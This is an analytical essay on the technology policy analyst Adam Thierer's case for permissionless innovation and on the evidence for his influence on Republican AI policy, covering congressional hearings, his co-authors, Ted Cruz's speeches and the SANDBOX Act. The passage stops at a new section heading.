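# Adam Thierer's influence on conservative and libertarian AI policy

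## Adam Thierer and the case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that people should be free to build and release new technology without asking the government first. He is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, and in recent years he has written mostly about artificial intelligence. In 2024 and 2025, Republicans in Congress and the second Trump administration took positions on AI that closely resemble his. It is hard to establish whether they got these positions from him, and the answer depends partly on exactly what he argues.

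Thierer entered policy work in 1991 at the Adam Smith Institute in London. He wrote about trade until, as he recalls in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, a conversation about "this thing called the internet" turned him to digital technology. He then worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, served as president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, before joining R Street. Of his ten books, the most relevant here is *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He expanded it in 2016, partly to answer the question readers asked him most often, which was when it makes sense to regulate a technology in advance. He followed it with *Evasive Entrepreneurs & the Future of Governance* in 2020.

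### The two defaults

Thierer's argument in the expanded *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) starts from what he calls the permission question: must the makers of a new technology get public officials' approval before they develop and release it? People who answer yes hold to the precautionary principle, which Thierer defines as the belief that society should curtail or disallow an innovation until its developers can prove that it will not harm individuals, groups, existing laws or cultural norms. People who answer no favour permissionless innovation. They would allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless somebody makes a compelling case beforehand that the invention will do serious harm. Both defaults allow exceptions, so the practical difference is who bears the burden of proof. Thierer insists that his is "not an absolutist position that denies any role for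 government". He did not invent the idea, and he credits Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, with tracing the network's economic benefits to permissionless innovation.

Thierer defines the precautionary principle as a test of no harm at all, which hardly anything can pass. Winter and Bullock name him when they set out the libertarian answer in *Radical Optionality*, a paper on how governments should regulate transformative AI. They give a milder account of the principle, in which governments facing potentially catastrophic risks should act decisively even without complete scientific certainty. A government could follow that rule and still leave most products alone, so an argument that refutes Thierer's version does not necessarily refute theirs.

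Thierer's main objection to prior approval is that it prevents benefits nobody ever sees. He takes the idea from Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist who told readers to count a policy's unseen effects as well as its visible ones. Thierer's main example is the internet. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". The people who imposed that restriction presumably meant well, but nobody could tell what it had prevented until the government opened the network to business in the early 1990s and online shops and search engines followed.

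He applies the same reasoning to personal data. In 2013 Edith Ramirez, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, said that data cannot be misused if companies never collect it. Thierer agrees, but answers that nobody can make anything useful from uncollected data either. He points out that engineers built translation and fraud detection tools from data that companies had gathered for other purposes.

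One difficulty here is that nobody can count services that never existed or accidents that a rule prevented. Thierer's answer is benefit-cost analysis, a formal comparison of what a proposed rule would gain and lose, and he expects the rule's supporters to show a clear gain. For a new technology the result will often be uncertain, and by his standard the rule would then not be adopted.

Thierer's other main argument is that neither regulators nor inventors can foresee how a fast-moving technology will develop. People find out by trying things, failing and adjusting, and he argues that requiring prior approval cuts that process short. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he quotes the writer J. Storrs Hall, who holds that over the last half century "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. The same reasoning underlies Thierer's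 later proposal for a learning period moratorium, a temporary block on new AI-specific rules.

### What remains when nobody has to ask

Under permissionless innovation, a company still faces consequences for a bad product. Thierer prefers remedies that apply after the fact, and the book lists many of them. Under the common law of torts, a firm pays damages if a court finds that its product was defective or that it failed to warn buyers of a danger. Contract law holds companies to their promises. The FTC can pursue "unfair or deceptive" practices, though to prove unfairness it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by countervailing benefits. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2024) added civil rights law and agencies' power to recall products. He argued that, with 436 federal departments already in place, Congress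 should give existing bodies a chance before creating a new one for AI.

The two approaches differ in who must act first. Under a licensing rule, the vendor of an AI tool that ranks job applicants must test it for bias, file the results with an agency and wait for approval before selling it. If the agency wrongly refuses or delays, the vendor loses sales, and applicants whom the tool would have treated better than a recruiter does lose out without ever knowing it. Under after-the-fact liability, the vendor can sell the tool at once, and a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination, gather evidence and bring a claim against the employer or perhaps the vendor. If the claim succeeds, the company pays damages. Until then, the applicants bear the harm, and those who never discover the discrimination are never compensated.

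Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between licensing and liability. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 300 of every 10,000 applicants a month, a good tool would cut that to 100, and a bad one would raise it to 500. If a six-month licensing review catches every bad tool but delays a good one, 1,200 more people are wrongly rejected during the delay (200 a month for six months). If a lawsuit takes two years to correct a bad tool, 4,800 more are wrongly rejected. On these figures, licensing does less damage than liability only if more than one tool in five is bad. Thierer's position in effect assumes that bad tools are rare and agencies are slow. He can also fairly argue that the threat of a lawsuit makes vendors test their tools before selling them, which lowers the share of bad ones.

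The case for relying on after-the-fact remedies is weaker where victims cannot tell that they have been harmed. A rejected applicant needs some account of why an algorithmic tool ranked her low, yet the principles Thierer attached to his testimony urge Congress to avoid requiring all algorithmic systems to be "explainable". In his 2016 book, Thierer prefers disclosure rules to stricter ones where regulation proves necessary. But after-the-fact remedies depend heavily on disclosure, and a general presumption against new mandates makes disclosure harder to get.

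### When precaution is justified

Thierer allows an exception where the possible harm is so grave that trial and error cannot continue. He gives uranium and bazookas as obvious cases, and he is more open to caution about human cloning and genetic experiments than about most digital technology. The book sets out the conditions in two columns:

| Precaution might make sense when harm is | Precaution generally does not make sense when harm is |
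|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Thierer writes that harm of the kind in the left-hand column could require "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle, but he wants policymakers to weigh costs and benefits first and to look for remedies short of regulation.

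It is unclear from the table whether a harm must meet all five conditions or only some. Thierer's later wording varies. In a key takeaway of his 2023 study of extreme AI risk, he joined the conditions with "or" and added harms "directly threatening to life and limb". In the March 2025 R Street Institute interview, he joined them with "and". The difference hardly matters for a hiring tool, but it determines whether the test is met by a technology that might kill a great many people, with unknown probability and at an unknown date.

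### The lesson of the 1990s

Thierer's favourite evidence is the history of American internet policy in the 1990s. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which set out how the government meant to treat business on the internet. It said that "the private sector should lead" and that governments should avoid "undue restrictions on electronic commerce". Where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". Thierer groups the framework with two statutes: the Telecommunications Act of 1996, whose Section 230 shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred discriminatory taxes on the internet. He says that together these gave entrepreneurs permission to go ahead. He told the House subcommittee that America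 let digital technologies be "born free", while Europe chose heavy-handed mandates. He pointed out that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was difficult to name any from Europe.

The journalist Jakub Kraus disputes this history in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. He does not mention Thierer, but he is answering Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm, who tell much the same story. Kraus grants that the story "carries weight" but says it omits government action from the same years, when the Justice Department brought an antitrust case that restricted Microsoft's behaviour and Congress passed both the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. He also argues that most of the major EU technology rules arrived long after American firms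 had become dominant, so they cannot fully explain why Europe fell behind. An earlier rule, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, may have discouraged investment in online advertising. Kraus thinks that having to deal with 27 national regulatory environments, along with matters such as visas and investment rules, did more to hold European companies back.

These examples do not all weaken Thierer's case equally. The Microsoft case was after-the-fact enforcement of an old statute, which is what he recommends. The copyright act cut both ways, as Kraus himself notes. The children's privacy act is a stronger counterexample, because it requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data, and the internet economy grew anyway. Thierer counts targeted laws on children's information among existing protections. That fits a moderate reading of his position, on which narrow advance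 rules do little harm, better than the stronger claim that freedom from such rules produced the boom.

Thierer's general case relies on liability taking the place of permission, but Section 230, the law he credits with much of the internet's success, also removed most liability from platforms. He defends this by arguing that courts should hold the user who did the harm responsible. When an AI model causes harm, there may be no such user, only a developer and a system that went wrong. The early internet is therefore weak evidence of how well lawsuits would discipline AI companies.

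### Biden's executive order

The policy Thierer opposed most was President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its strictest provisions applied to developers of the largest models, provisionally defined as those whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers had to tell the federal government when they were training or planning to train such a model, how they protected its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination by algorithms and encouraged the FTC to police the AI market.

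Thierer told the subcommittee in March 2024 that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by restraining a technology with a law meant to encourage production. He cited a letter in which twenty state attorneys general made the same complaint. He found some provisions reasonable but said the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

That last charge overstates what Biden did. A developer had to report its test results but did not need approval to release the model, so by Thierer's own test of whether innovators need permission, the order was closer to his position than to the one he opposes. His objection to the legal basis is stronger, since Congress had never voted for such a scheme. He also observed that another president could change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen", as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

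### Harm that nobody can correct

After-the-fact remedies work only if someone is left to sue and the company can pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on catastrophic risk shaped much of the debate about advanced AI, concluded in 2002: "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." There would be no chance to learn from a failure. Winter and Bullock add that people tend to recognise exponential trends too late to respond well, which is a problem in lesser disasters too. In early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu, and for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off while the industry kept growing about 25 percent a year. A policy of waiting for evidence of harm works badly if the evidence arrives at the same time as the harm.

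Thierer (2023) addresses Bostrom's objection at length in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He accepts that "some degree of precautionary principle-based regulation may be required" for autonomous weapons, his clearest case, and he is willing to consider precaution for pervasive police use of facial recognition. But he rejects a pause on advanced AI or a global regulator, mainly because he thinks neither could work. He argues that states will not give up a capability their adversaries are building, and that signing a treaty does not ensure they will comply, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale.

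Thierer thinks enforcement would itself be dangerous. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to catch people before they could use a destructive technology. Thierer replies that no body could run such a system everywhere, and that trying would invite repression and frighten scientists away from research that reduces other risks. In a later post in *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he contrasted the "very real existential risk" of authoritarian control of computation and science with the "hypothetic" one from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

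Much of this is persuasive against a world government but less so against smaller measures such as Biden's reporting rules, which need no global surveillance. Thierer's Cold War precedent doesn't settle much either. Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government monopolised the major weapons. No government did, and humanity survived. But states also negotiated treaties in those decades, the world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 to under 14,000, and Thierer concedes that nobody can say how much the treaties contributed. His dismissal of a danger as hypothetical also depends on the "and" reading of his conditions. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might be catastrophic and irreversible without being demonstrably probable or immediate, and on the "or" reading that could be enough to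 meet them.

By September 2026 the proposals had become more drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish certain violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), calling it an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech and warning that "a new age of AI radicalism is upon us". They also argue that it contradicts Sanders's earlier plan to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits, since a ban would shrink those profits.

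To show what a pause would put at risk, they cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. The figure supports their economic point, but it weakens Thierer's 2023 argument that computing power is far harder to control than uranium, partly because people could do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware. Data centres on the scale of the 2026 projection are large, costly and easy to find, so a government could probably stop the biggest training runs on its own soil. Getting China to do the same would be harder, and the bill only directs the administration to seek international agreements.

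## Co-authors, think tanks and hearings

Thierer often writes with co-authors, and several of them testify to Congress themselves or have worked in government. Their joint papers and the hearing records show whom he worked with and which lawmakers heard him. In a few cases they also show someone else using his work.

### Neil Chilson and the "FDA for algorithms"

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He and Thierer wrote their best-known joint paper in June 2023. A few weeks earlier, senators had discussed licensing powerful AI systems at a hearing where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for regulation of his industry. Some politicians wanted an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

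In the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Chilson and Thierer argued that a new agency makes sense only if it gathers expertise that existing agencies lack. The people who can judge whether AI is safe in a car or a medical device already work for the agencies that regulate those products. An agency responsible for every use of AI would have to duplicate all of that expertise, and would become what they called a "shadow legislator". They also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Leading AI firms would help write the first rules and would gain from any that raised their rivals' costs.

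These two objections do not fit together well. Chilson and Thierer say that single-industry regulators are the most prone to capture. But by their own account an AI agency would cover the whole economy, while the existing agencies they prefer mostly oversee particular industries. The capture argument is strongest against an agency that licenses only the few companies building the largest models. The expertise argument is weaker against such an agency, because those models raise many of the same technical questions.

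Chilson and Thierer expected Congress to settle for compulsory audits if it could not agree on an agency, and they opposed those too. Unlike an accountant checking whether a ledger adds up, an auditor of algorithms has to decide how much privacy should count against accuracy or safety, and no scientific test settles that. Developers also update their systems weekly or even daily, so audits would often be out of date before they were finished. The two proposed that officials examine each use of AI separately, see what market pressure, voluntary codes and existing agencies already do about its risks, and give priority to serious risks that remain.

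They repeated the argument in 2026, this time to a Republican administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Chilson and Thierer answered with the history of beta blockers. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. They cite estimates that such delays cost thousands of lives a year. They add that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. But they do not count the harm that the FDA has prevented, for instance by keeping thalidomide off the American market, though Bastiat's reasoning requires counting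 those unseen benefits too.

Hassett's idea went no further, but on 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a special export licence to distribute two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting them off for every customer. Two days later, in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer condemned the order as arbitrary and unexplained, although they had little sympathy for Anthropic's own views on regulation. They asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", a law covering the most capable models, with clear standards and civilian control. This was a real change from 2023, when they had wanted officials to address AI one use at a time.

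Chilson cited the post in his written testimony to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 30 June 2026. This put their joint argument before Congress, but it does not show that any member adopted it. The exchange publicised in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026) was about China. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked how Chinese companies had got ahead in open-source AI, and Chilson replied that they "had no alternative" because they could not match America's closed models.

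Chilson pays more attention than Thierer to open-source models, and he makes a narrower case against state laws. He told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that a state's policy stops being an experiment "once the fumes escape the hood" and companies across the country have to change their products. Thierer usually begins his argument with what the country loses when innovators need permission.

Chilson and Thierer's 2026 argument also appeared at the Cato Institute. In July, Juan Londoño (2026) warned in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". Hassett had made the FDA comparison famous, but Chilson and Thierer had added "worse than", so Londoño had quite possibly read them.

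### Jennifer Huddleston and soft law

Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow in technology policy at Cato, once worked with Thierer at the Mercatus Center. In 2018 she, Thierer and Ryan Hagemann wrote *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, a paper on how American agencies deal with new technology. It starts from the "pacing problem", the idea that technology tends to change faster than the law can. They found that agencies overseeing drones, driverless cars and medical technology were already turning to soft law, meaning guidance, standards and voluntary codes that shape conduct without being legally binding. They concluded that, for better or worse, soft law would become the normal way of governing many technologies.

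Hagemann explained how soft law is made in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*. An agency typically brings together companies, academics and public interest groups to try to agree on best practices or other non-binding norms. His main example is the Department of Transportation's guidelines for self-driving cars. Hagemann acknowledged that conservatives dislike how soft law expands agencies' power, while progressives think it is too lenient on industry.

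Huddleston shared some of the conservative worry. In *Is 'soft law' the solution for tech policy problems?*, published in The Hill, she supported soft law but warned that it could turn into "soft despotism" unless legislatures and courts kept it in check. Thierer predicted in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022) that soft law would become the dominant approach to AI as well.

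A recent case partly supports his view. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions open. But four months earlier the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so the companies may not have felt free to refuse. Huddleston's warning applies to that kind of agreement.

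Jennifer Huddleston states her own position on AI most clearly in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* (2025), which she sent to the Justice Department and the National Economic Council. She argues that AI crosses state lines by nature, so if it needs regulating, Congress should do it. States would keep control of matters such as police use of AI and their own purchases. She also wants Congress to give agencies narrow powers aimed at particular harms, modeled on the children's privacy act, which gave the FTC specific authority over one problem.

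Three times in these comments, Huddleston cites work that Thierer co-wrote: on the damage a patchwork of state laws could do, on the proposed moratorium, and on the danger of giving an agency power over AI in general. These citations are direct evidence that another analyst used his work to advise the government. But she had been his colleague and co-author years before, so they do not show that he changed her mind.

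Huddleston differs from Thierer mainly in what she worries about. He writes most about lost innovation, while she writes most about agency power, privacy and speech. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed a national AI framework. The Cato Institute praised its light touch but drew on Huddleston's work to object that the framework's age checks could threaten every user's privacy and speech. Cato has since continued to support a narrow federal law. After the November 2026 elections, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that the threat of a presidential veto gave Congress a reason to pass one.

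### Other allies

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, wrote a June 2025 article with Thierer answering questions about the moratorium. Frazier testified alongside Thierer in the House that September. Thierer also wrote a 2025 article against state AI laws with Dean Ball and Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE. Ball then became a White House adviser and helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which makes him the most direct link to federal policy among Thierer's co-authors.

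But Ball does not share all of Thierer's views. By early 2026 he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, according to its *Quarterly Update Q1 2026*. In *Leviathan Waking*, he compared the Anthropic dispute to a country swinging within weeks from drug rules "implausibly laissez-faire for the level of risk" to incomprehensibly strict ones. Thierer would more readily agree that the later policy was too strict than that the earlier one was too lax.

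The phrase "permissionless innovation" has also spread beyond the people who write with him. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, used it twice in a May 2025 statement, *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, which credited a bipartisan House task force with a roadmap "grounded in permissionless innovation". NetChoice has some connection to Thierer's circle, since Silicon Flatirons' biographical page *Jennifer Huddleston* lists her as a former NetChoice policy counsel. Thierer himself credits Vint Cerf with the idea, so NetChoice's use of the phrase does not show where it got it.

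### Thierer before Congress

Thierer testified about AI at least six times between March 2024 and September 2025:

| Date | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | House Oversight (subcommittee) | "White House Overreach on AI" |
| June 2024 | Joint Economic Committee | AI and economic growth |
| April 2025 | House Science (subcommittee) | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company |
| May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce (subcommittee) | AI regulation and US leadership |
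| June 2025 | House Oversight | Federal agencies' use of AI |
| September 2025 | House Judiciary (subcommittee) | State AI laws and a national strategy |

Thierer's main request became more specific over time. At the first hearing, he asked for a national framework based on the internet policy of the 1990s. In May 2025, he asked for a moratorium on state AI regulation. By September, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models and state-mandated audits for algorithmic bias. He also wanted a standing group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to settle other disputes between federal and state policy.

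He returned to Energy and Commerce on 26 March 2026 for a hearing on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and again presented himself as an advocate of permissionless innovation. In his *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2026), he asked Congress to phase out most old telecom and media rules within two or three years. He argued that the act had helped the internet mainly by leaving it alone, which qualifies his usual praise for the act. He also recalled working closely with members of the same committee on the act in the early 1990s, so his access there long predates the debate over AI.

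### The hearing of 21 May 2025

The May 2025 hearing shows how members of each party received his case. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, records that the Republican chairman, Gus Bilirakis, opened by saying that longstanding laws already regulated AI and that heavy-handed rules could crush small startups. John Joyce, another Republican, attacked the European Union's AI Act and complained that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. Thierer then made all of these points in his testimony and quoted the full committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, in support. The committee had approved the moratorium a week earlier. These Republicans had taken their positions before Thierer testified that day, though they may have learned the argument from his earlier work, from industry or from each other.

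Democrats attacked the moratorium more than they attacked Thierer. Jan Schakowsky said the right length for it was "zero time". Lori Trahan called it an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", though she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. The two sides also disagreed about the House task force that NetChoice had praised. Before the witnesses spoke, Kim Schrier read a statement from Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, who complained that Republicans were touting the task force's report although it offered only broad concepts and recommended a study of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Thierer later cited the report's 85 recommendations when he called for national leadership on AI.

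Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, challenged Thierer's trust in existing law. She described automated systems that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. Both cases show that much harm can happen before anyone corrects it, but they involved public benefits, so they are not direct evidence that lawsuits fail against companies selling AI products.

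Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, raised a harder objection in September. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) records his warning that a law overriding state AI rules would also wipe out common-law claims unless it explicitly preserved them. He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices also covered common-law duties. Thierer relies on those claims to discipline companies that don't need prior approval. According to the R Street Institute, he told the subcommittee that civil rights and consumer protection laws would be exempt. Those exemptions would not preserve ordinary negligence suits unless Congress also wrote an exception for them.

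At the same hearing, Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked Thierer about his proposal to give NIST a larger role in setting standards for frontier models. Her question about a specific recommendation is better evidence that she listened to him than a speech repeating her party's existing views would have been.

### What access can prove

The majority party picks most of the witnesses at a congressional hearing, and it usually picks people who will support its case. Thierer's invitations show that Republicans knew his work and found it useful, but not whether he persuaded them or they chose him because he already agreed with them. The joint papers are also weak evidence of influence, because people tend to write with colleagues who already share their views.

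Money could also explain some of the agreement. The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded Cato and has been a major donor to Mercatus, where Thierer and Huddleston both worked. A donor who funds people already inclined to his views would help produce this network even if Thierer had never persuaded anyone in it. Thierer also has ties to business. He served on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose witness sat beside him in May 2025 and also supported a moratorium. Thierer and Chilson's attack on the Commerce Department in June 2026 is evidence that they don't simply follow the Republican Party. It is weaker evidence that they are independent of donors, since anyone who funds think tanks to oppose regulation would probably have welcomed it.

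## Shared arguments in Ted Cruz's speeches and federal policy

If Thierer shaped what politicians said about AI, his arguments should appear in their speeches and documents after he made them, preferably in wording few others used. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, is the politician whose arguments most closely match Thierer's. By Kraus's count, about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in the current Congress have gone to that committee. But the earliest close match is a document from the first Trump administration.

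### The 2020 budget office memo

Vought (2020) told federal agencies in a November 2020 memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, that they "must avoid a precautionary approach" that held AI to "an impossibly high standard". Russell Vought was then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' regulations. He wanted agencies to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace, and to consider waivers and pilot programmes as alternatives to new rules. He said they could also act against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that prevented a national market. Much of what Republicans asked for in 2025 has a precedent in this memo, although Vought was writing about AI built for particular tasks and expected agencies to treat riskier uses more strictly.

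The memo's sentence about precaution resembles Thierer's long-standing criticism of the precautionary principle, but it cannot have come from his comment on the memo. The sentence was already in the draft that OMB released in January 2020, from which Federal Times (2020) quoted it. Thierer commented on the draft two months later. In *OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance*, Thierer (2020) quoted the same sentence with approval and called the guidance "consistent with the principle of permissionless innovation".

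Thierer's earlier work could have influenced the Trump administration's draft guidance on regulating AI, since he and his colleagues had been filing comments on AI policy since 2016. But other people were using the same vocabulary. The American Action Forum's *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) cites a 2019 paper on how the precautionary principle holds back AI from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Trump's AI Framework & the Future of Emerging Tech Governance* (2020), Thierer himself traced the draft to the Clinton internet framework and to the guidance on regulation that every administration since Reagan's had issued.

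In the final version, OMB added a clause about international competition to the sentence, warning that a precautionary approach "could undermine America's position as the global leader in AI innovation". Thierer had mainly asked for a single government-wide site where the public could find agencies' guidance on AI, but Vought told each agency to post its AI plan on its own site.

Some of the same people also returned in 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) identified the chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, as the first Trump administration's AI policy lead. In the second, he directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which collected public comments for the AI Action Plan. Kratsios would not have needed a think tank to suggest returning to his own earlier policy. By then, Thierer was quoting the 2020 memo as a model when he addressed Congress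 and the White House.

### Cruz's speeches, 2023 to 2025

Cruz says he held Congress's first hearing on AI in 2016. His later position was largely in place by September 2023, when he submitted a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*. He credited American success on the internet to a bipartisan decision in the 1990s to avoid heavy government intervention, and said Europe had made a mistake by regulating early. He argued that existing laws such as the Civil Rights Act already applied to AI, and opposed licensing, a new agency and mandatory impact assessments. Thierer and many others had already taken the same positions.

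In one case, Cruz's version came first. "Instead of riling fears and pausing AI development, let's pause before we regulate," he said. Eight months later, Thierer proposed the learning period moratorium in a post that opened with the same argument. He wrote that some critics wanted to pause AI, but "the pause most needed today is on overzealous regulatory proposals". He attached the post to his June 2024 testimony, Thierer (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. Thierer may have taken the line from Cruz, but more likely each thought of it separately, since it is an obvious reply to the campaign for a pause.

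The September 2023 release also contains the closest thing to an acknowledgement of Thierer. Below Cruz's own remarks, his office reprinted extracts from statements that ITIF, Cato and R Street had filed for the hearing. The R Street extract, which names no author, warns that many algorithmic audits "would be obsolete before they were completed", as Chilson and Thierer had argued three months earlier. Cruz's staff had therefore read this argument and thought it worth publicising. But they gave the R Street extract no more prominence than the other two, and a politician's office tends to reprint people who already agree with him.

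In 2024 Cruz and Phil Gramm retold the Clinton story in an op-ed, *Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash*. Thierer cited Cruz as well, linking to the op-ed in his moratorium post.

The closest match in wording came that July. At a hearing on AI and privacy, Cruz praised a system that lets Americans "compete without having to obtain permission from all-knowing bureaucrats", according to a Senate Commerce Committee release. In his post less than two months earlier, Thierer had complained of policies that force innovators "through a maze of bureaucrats to get a permission slip". Later in July, Cruz attacked regulatory capture and spoke of "the individual's freedom to innovate", according to another committee release. Thierer had called the freedom to innovate "the cornerstone of American technology policy" in June. The timing is consistent with Cruz having read Thierer, but free-market conservatives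 have complained about permission and bureaucrats for decades. Cruz did not use the phrase "permissionless innovation" in either statement.

Cruz and Thierer disagree about soft law. Thierer expects most AI governance to come from guidance and voluntary standards, and in March 2025 he asked the administration to keep NIST's voluntary approach. At a hearing that May, Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation" and guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If Cruz had taken his policy from Thierer, he would probably have taken this part too. Cruz's suspicion of soft law is closer to Jennifer Huddleston's warning about "soft despotism".

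### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Cruz released a five-part framework for AI legislation. In a speech published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed its aims as faster permits and economic growth, free speech, an end to the patchwork of state laws, action against AI-enabled fraud, and the defence of human dignity. The same day he introduced the first bill, the SANDBOX Act. It would set up a federal regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under a temporary waiver of certain regulations.

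For example, a federal rule requires lenders to explain why they turned down an application for credit, which makes it hard to use AI models that nobody fully understands. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked the administration to relax the rule. As Kraus describes the bill, a bank could apply for a waiver and explain how it would "reasonably mitigate" the foreseeable risks. The agency responsible for the rule would review the application. If it refused, the bank could appeal to OSTP, which would have the final say. A waiver would last up to two years, and OSTP could renew it four times, for a total of up to ten years. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, his op-ed supporting the bill, Cruz adds that companies would have to report benefits and unexpected incidents to the agency regularly.

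The bill would also let OSTP create faster procedures for waiving particular rules. OSTP would need the agencies' approval, but if they refused, it could appeal and decide the appeal itself. Each year it would send Congress a list of regulations to amend or repeal, and both chambers could act on the list by simple majority, without a Senate filibuster.

The programme could not waive federal statutes or state laws, or take away a consumer's right to sue. Criminal liability would remain for any offence that the waiver did not expressly cover. If a statute also required the bank to give its reasons, the bank would still have to give them even if the regulation were waived.

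The bill would suspend regulations but keep lawsuits, which fits Thierer's preference for remedies after the fact. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* welcomed the bill as a way to bring trial and error into policymaking. But a company in a sandbox would still need an official's permission to ignore a rule, and OSTP's control over appeals would give the White House considerable room to favour companies it liked.

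The idea of AI sandboxes did not come specifically from Thierer either. Spain, Singapore, Utah and Texas have them running or planned, Vought recommended waivers in 2020, and Cruz cites British sandboxes as his example. Even the European Union's AI Act, which Cruz cites as a warning, requires every member state to set one up.

### How strong the link to Cruz is

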